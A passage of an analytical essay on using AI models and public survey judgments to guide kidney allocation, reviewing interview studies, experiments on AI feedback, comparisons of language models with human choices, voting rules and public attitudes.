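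Many earlier studies score patients with a linear model, a weighted sum of their features, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. But some participants cared only whether a patient had any dependents. One said the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar transformations.

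How much one feature mattered could also depend on another. Two people said that dependents should count only if the dependents or the patient were young. Freedman and colleagues' eight scores could reflect some interactions, because each combination of features had its own score. But each feature had only two values, so the scores could not show a threshold.

When a choice was difficult, people simplified it. They ignored small differences, or compared the patients on the most important feature and moved to the next feature only if the patients were close on the first. Some counted points for each patient. Many thought adding up weighted features best described what they did but, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would have expected, they couldn't give precise weights.

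Participants could also make the same choice for different reasons. Some held drinking or smoking against a patient because they thought it predicted poor care of the new kidney, and others because they thought the patient was to blame. A model fitted to choices might give drinking or smoking the same weight for both groups. The difference would matter if a patient had recovered from an addiction, since recovery addresses the worry about future care but not necessarily the blame.

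Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgments, and several wanted more information about the patients.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation. They suggested it could screen patients by criteria people had set, or be more impartial than a person. One participant liked the idea of following a fair program's answer without feeling guilty. Seventeen urged caution and considerable human oversight, mainly because of possible errors, bias and lack of empathy. Several wanted a person to make the final decision. Another participant worried that AI systems "don't think like me". This is a fair objection to a linear model if that person reasons in thresholds.

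Twenty interviews can't establish how common these habits are, and people's explanations may not match what drove their choices. A linear model might also predict well even if it misdescribes the reasoning. But the proposal was partly to help explain how people decide, so the reasoning matters.

### When the prediction changes the judgment

A model that advises people may also change the judgments it is supposed to predict. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by telling people that an AI had assessed their values, when the assessment was random.

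In one experiment, 91 people made ten choices between a patient with a longer life expectancy and a patient with more dependents. They then read that they cared a lot about one of these features, and made the same ten choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 322 people first rated statements about other features. Most then received an assessment of what they cared about, before they had chosen between any patients. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 56% of the time on average, compared with 45% for people who got no assessment. People who read that they cared more about dependents chose that patient 40% of the time, or 49% if the researchers also asked whether they agreed with the assessment.

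This is weak evidence of influence. The p-values for the life-expectancy groups were 0.056 and 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the results for dependents were far from significant. In a poster on the research, Chan and colleagues also report that feedback had a stronger effect when it supposedly came from expert psychologists.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted norms. Answers from an AI that explained its choices swayed participants about as much as answers from a human majority did. This is a concern for advisory tools, which would probably need to give reasons.

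Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surgeon would form his own view before consulting the model, which seems wise. In the 2020 research, feedback had no visible effect on people who had already made ten choices, though the two experiments differed in other ways too. If a model keeps learning from a surgeon's decisions after it begins to advise him, there is a further risk that its predictions will become more accurate simply because he has started to follow them.

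### Can language models stand in for people?

Researchers might ask a large language model instead of surveying people, because surveys are slow and people are inconsistent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) compared nine models' answers with the human answers from several of the studies above. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

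The models generally agreed with the human majority that a younger patient should come before an older one and a lighter drinker before a heavier one. They matched the majority less reliably on number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer. On Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models followed one feature rigidly. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. On several of Boerstler and colleagues' divisive questions, most models preferred the patient most people had rejected.

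The models' answers also varied less. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2–6% for the eight models with reported figures. This comparison is limited because the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people. One person asked the same easy question repeatedly would also nearly always give the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single system for many decisions, so its answers should reflect the range of human opinion. That is a reason not to treat one model's answer as the public's, but a consistent allocation policy would also have to settle on one answer.

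The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy on forced choices, about the same as a simple decision tree (78%). The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

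Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite with newer models. They tested 12:

- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B (all April 2026)
- GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026)
- Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026)
- Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024)

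The two patients were the same except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. Patient B had since stopped and had the same prospects as Patient A. In an earlier study of people, 68% gave the kidney to Patient A and 3% to Patient B, and the rest decided randomly. The language models decided randomly in 83% of trials. Like people, they judged Patient B responsible for the behavior, but they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

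The share of random decisions fell to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. Calling the random option "flip a coin" reduced the share only slightly in the five models they checked.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2025 results to the patients in the earlier study, who differed in features such as age and dependents that give a model an accepted reason to choose. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the earlier questions varied only the patients' drinking, and the models usually chose the lighter drinker. But those questions did not say that the patients' medical prospects were equal, so the models may have treated drinking as a medical risk. Only Llama 3.3 70B was in both studies, so the results may also differ because newer models behave differently.

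Language models therefore look like a poor substitute for asking people. They are most accurate on easy questions, where a survey is least needed, and their answers to hard ones seem to depend on the model and the wording.

### Better questions and better models

The simplest remedy is to let respondents decline to choose, as McElfresh and colleagues recommend. Researchers could also repeat some questions over several sessions, which would at least show which respondents' answers are too unstable to model from a single survey.

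The best response depends on why a person's answers changed. If their views have developed, Keswani and colleagues suggest methods that give recent answers more weight. If the changes are noise, methods that tolerate noisy data make more sense. If the person uses many features in every session, researchers could point out the inconsistencies and ask for further thought. To learn which case applies, Keswani and colleagues would add short interviews to the surveys. Researchers could also describe two patients, leave out one fact about one of them, and ask what value would make their claims equal, which would show more directly where the person's preference switches.

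Keswani and colleagues propose models that combine rules with weights. A model of one participant might compare years of life first, turn to dependents if the patients were close on that measure, and use a weighted sum only if the rules gave no answer. Such a model would be readable and closer to how people describe their reasoning, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it predicts better. Dickerson and colleagues' study is modestly encouraging, because its decision tree, which is also built from rules, predicted people's answers on forced choices about as well as a neural network did.

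## Should the public's combined judgments guide the decision?

Even if researchers solved these problems and could accurately predict which patient people would choose, a transplant network would still need a reason to follow the prediction, because the public might be wrong.

### Opinion as evidence

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this objection in terms of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone. Even if most people would give a kidney to the younger patient, it doesn't follow that the younger patient ought to get it. Some of them may be expressing a personal desire or a prejudice. On this view, researchers who use a survey only to summarize a culture's preferences don't commit the fallacy, but a designer who treats the summary as a moral guide probably does.

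Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept much of this. They write that no survey can show which features really should influence who gets a kidney, and they don't want an AI to tell people what is truly moral. They avoid the fallacy because they treat an ideal observer's judgment only as evidence. They reason that such an observer should know what is wrong if anyone does, but it is hard to say how much weight a prediction of the observer's judgment deserves. A doctor can check whether a symptom is good evidence of a disease with a biopsy, but nobody has a comparable test for moral judgments.

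In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI* (2023), Conitzer notes that learning from people gives at best human-level morality, although combining many people's judgments may vote out individuals' errors. An error that most people share would survive the vote, so AID depends on its corrections to remove such errors.

Correcting for bias requires a list of biases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define a biased judgment as one that results from a cognitive bias or from a feature, such as race or attractiveness, that should not affect it. This is a moral definition because it depends on what should affect a judgment. They take the list from their survey and add that one could exclude the features on other grounds. Those other grounds matter because a survey would not identify race as a bias in a society where most people openly favored one race. Similarly, nearly all their respondents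 thought age should count, so the corrections would leave its influence in place even if someone regards it as prejudice against old people.

Correcting for ignorance seems to need fewer moral assumptions, since hardly anyone defends judging in ignorance. But someone still has to choose which facts respondents see. Those who read about relapse among heavy drinkers may judge a drinker more harshly than those who read about the genetics of addiction, even if both accounts are true.

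Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, doubts that idealized values are always better than ordinary ones. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Baum points out that designers must decide whether people should reflect alone or discuss in groups, for how long, and what to do about any contradictions that remain. Idealizing values may also make them worse. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led to the view that having children is wrong and humanity should die out.

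People may also have no stable values for the corrections to uncover. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare corrected judgments to a speaker's competence in a language, rather than to what the speaker actually says. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that people construct their values to fit the situation, so no one is ever free of bias and able to report their true values. They were criticizing a similar proposal in Giubilini and Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* for an ideal-observer program that works from each user's own principles. The inconsistent answers in the kidney surveys fit this criticism, but people with stable values could also give inconsistent answers if they responded carelessly.

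Conitzer has since expressed some of these doubts. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2024), Conitzer notes that moral reasoning, unlike logic or strategic decision-making, has no broadly accepted mathematical framework, which makes it less clear how far to trust an AI with moral decisions.

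The corrections therefore bring back some of the moral assumptions that AID's designers hoped to avoid. These assumptions are much weaker than a complete moral theory, and most people would accept the ones about factual errors. AID is least convincing where researchers have to decide which of people's reasons are prejudices.

### Who counts, and how?

Seth Baum argues more broadly that society has no single view for an AI to adopt. Designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement) and how to combine the answers (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the people they consult, because they must first decide whom to consult. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

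All three decisions arise in kidney allocation. The people with standing could be taxpayers, patients, donors or doctors. Children also need kidneys but don't normally take surveys, so an adult would have to answer for them. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in method. The variation could affect any policy that counts years of life, because a 30-year-old may gain some of those years decades from now.

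Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow listed reasonable conditions for ranking three or more options. A rule should work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent group ranking, and put A above B if everyone does. The group's ranking of A and B should also depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

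Practical rules therefore give something up, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three patients:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- **Borda count** gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
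- **Instant runoff** eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. To break the circle, the rule ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B in first place.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, side with Seth Baum against Conitzer and colleagues. They distinguish between combining different people's judgments and combining the moral considerations that bear on one decision. In their view, combining judgments can't replace combining considerations and only moves the moral choices into the design of the procedure, where they are often harder to see.

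However, Conitzer and colleagues don't claim the procedure is neutral. They treat whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers as open problems. They think consulting a broad group in a principled way would probably be fairer, be less likely to miss something important, and win wider support. Their paper is mainly about language models, which companies train partly on people's ratings of different answers. This training already combines the ratings, and some standard approaches implicitly use a Borda count. A known flaw of that rule is that adding a near-copy of an existing option can change which of the others wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, likewise describes how social choice theory helps identify such failures.

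The kidney study also in effect used a voting rule, though Freedman and colleagues presented its eight scores as a statistical estimate. The scores rank the patient profiles in the same order as a Borda count would, because every respondent judged every pair.

Seth Baum acknowledges that designers who start from a fixed moral theory face similar questions, such as whether future generations count. A committee that writes allocation rules without a survey must also decide whose interests matter. The objection refutes the claim that a survey avoids moral choices, but it doesn't show that a committee would make better ones.

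Unlike a fixed theory, a survey can be manipulated. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum warns that people could manipulate society's values to influence an AI that follows those values. Individuals can also misstate their views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average would be 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes this particular incentive.

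### Majorities and minorities

The best-known attempt to derive ethics for machines from a crowd's judgments is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which group of characters the car should sacrifice to save another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a dataset of 18.3 million such choices from 1.3 million people. Its method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of the outcomes, then averages the weights across everyone.

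Averaging sounds like a fair compromise, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that it gives a minority less than its share. Their model has two groups, each with identical members. An arrow represents each group's weights, and a wider angle between the arrows means that the groups disagree more often. The averaged arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. If the minority is a share α of the population and the angle between the groups is φ, the angle δ between the averaged arrow and the majority's is given by:

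tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority gets its way in a fraction δ/φ of the disputed cases. A 40% minority gets its way in about 37% of them when the arrows are at right angles, but only 26% when they are 150° apart.

Strategic answers make things worse for the minority. The majority can always report false weights that make the average match its true weights. Whenever neither group would gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Using the median of each weight instead removes an individual's incentive to lie, but then the majority wins every disputed case even if everyone is honest. Respondents to an anonymous kidney survey have little reason to exaggerate, though organized groups in a public consultation might.

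Feffer and colleagues also consider a lottery, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Suppose 60 people rank age first and 40 rank dependents first. In each of 100 cases, a 35-year-old with no dependents and a 50-year-old with two children need the same kidney. Under majority rule, the younger patient gets the kidney every time. If the system instead draws a new person for each case, about 60 kidneys go to the younger patients and 40 to the parents.

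The lottery gives the minority its full share, gives every patient a chance and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. But under majority rule, 60% of people get the result they favor in every case, compared with an average of 52% under the lottery. Two parents in identical circumstances could also get different answers by chance. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have criticized such lotteries for leaving too much to chance and for ignoring everyone except the person drawn. If five of the 100 people ranked patients by race, the lottery would also let race decide about 5% of cases unless somebody had already excluded it.

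Averaging may be the better compromise here, despite its bias toward the majority. The number of dependents would then decide some cases, such as when one patient is only slightly younger and the other has four children. Under a case-by-case majority vote, dependents would not count whenever the 60 people saw any difference in age.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree could sometimes have separate systems. This wouldn't work for a single national waiting list. AID would at least show how far people disagree, because it models each person's judgments before combining them. Using the public's judgments only to break ties, as in Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, also limits the harm a majority could do, since its preferences can't reduce the planned number of transplants.

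However, the patients who don't receive a kidney are not necessarily the people who were outvoted. Many 70-year-olds may agree that younger patients should come first. If almost everyone thinks so, no voting rule will protect the older patients who suffer as a result. Protecting them would require a limit on what a vote can decide, like the rule against using race.

### A reason for the refused patient

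A patient who doesn't get a kidney may ask why, and "a model predicted that people would choose someone else" would be a poor answer. With AID's readable models, the hospital could at least tell the patient, for instance, that age was a factor.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that such an explanation isn't enough. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs on legitimate grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. A patient could understand this algorithm perfectly and still have a legitimate complaint.

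AID's features supply motivating reasons at best. They may show why respondents favored one patient, although people in the group's interviews sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg seem aware of this limit. They criticize opaque models because these can't reveal why people judge certain acts to be wrong, "much less why they are wrong". AID helps explain why people make such judgments, but not why the acts are wrong.

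Their best reply is that a readable model lets people look for a justification, though people still have to supply the argument themselves. Once a network knows that its rule favors younger patients, it can argue that they will probably gain more years of life, and the refused patient can dispute that. The network could add that the rule came from a fair public process, which is how democracies justify many laws to people who dislike them. This gives the patient a reason to accept the network's authority, though not to think that the rule is right.

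Babic and colleagues also conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain how it works. This would make AID's readability less important than Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest. But it is hard to see how a hospital could justify refusing a particular patient without knowing which facts about the patient made the difference.

### Public attitudes

The public may care less about explanations than philosophers do. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) asked 172 people in the UK to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. On average, they gave the most points to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy.

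About 69% of respondents found it acceptable to use AI in liver allocation, compared with 84% for medicine in general. Most expected AI to be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than humans. However, 73% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, and 62% agreed it would dehumanize healthcare. Respondents were split on whether AI should learn from past human decisions (41%) or follow objectives that people program into it (35%).

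Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues think that such support would give the use of AI democratic legitimacy if larger studies confirm it. Their sample was small, and they describe the answers as relatively intuitive. They chose not to ask people to pick between AI and a human because earlier studies had found that people generally prefer a human for medical and ethical decisions. They also did not ask about a system that learns from public surveys, so support for AID could be higher or lower.

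About 11% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate livers. Even a modest fall in donations could cause more deaths than better allocation would prevent. Researchers would need to find out whether these people would otherwise have donated.

### Doctors' moral skills

In the same survey, 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. That safeguard works only if the committee can still judge cases well for itself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss the worry that people who rely on moral advice from machines will get less practice at moral judgment and lose the skill. They compare this to drivers whose sense of direction declines because they always use GPS. They also consider moral skill valuable in itself, so its loss would matter even if the machine's decisions were good.

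Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use GPS to argue the opposite. Drivers follow it because they know they are often ignorant or confused, and they are often right to do so. The two philosophers expect the benefits of a moral AI to outweigh any loss of skill.

There is little evidence on either side. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer none. Research on navigation shows that people can lose a skill by handing it to a machine, but comparing patients' claims to a kidney is a very different skill.

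The design of the system probably matters. Landes and colleagues distinguish between deferring to an adviser and using its advice as a prompt to think for oneself. A friend can tell someone that it's raining, or point to the window so they can see for themselves. Forming a view before consulting the model, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surgeon would, is closer to looking out of the window. But the surgeon might simply defer at 3 a.m. with minutes to decide.

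American surgeons may have less to lose than the objection suggests, because the national system already ranks transplant candidates for them. The risk is greater for the committees that write the ranking rules, if they let survey results replace debate about what the rules should be.
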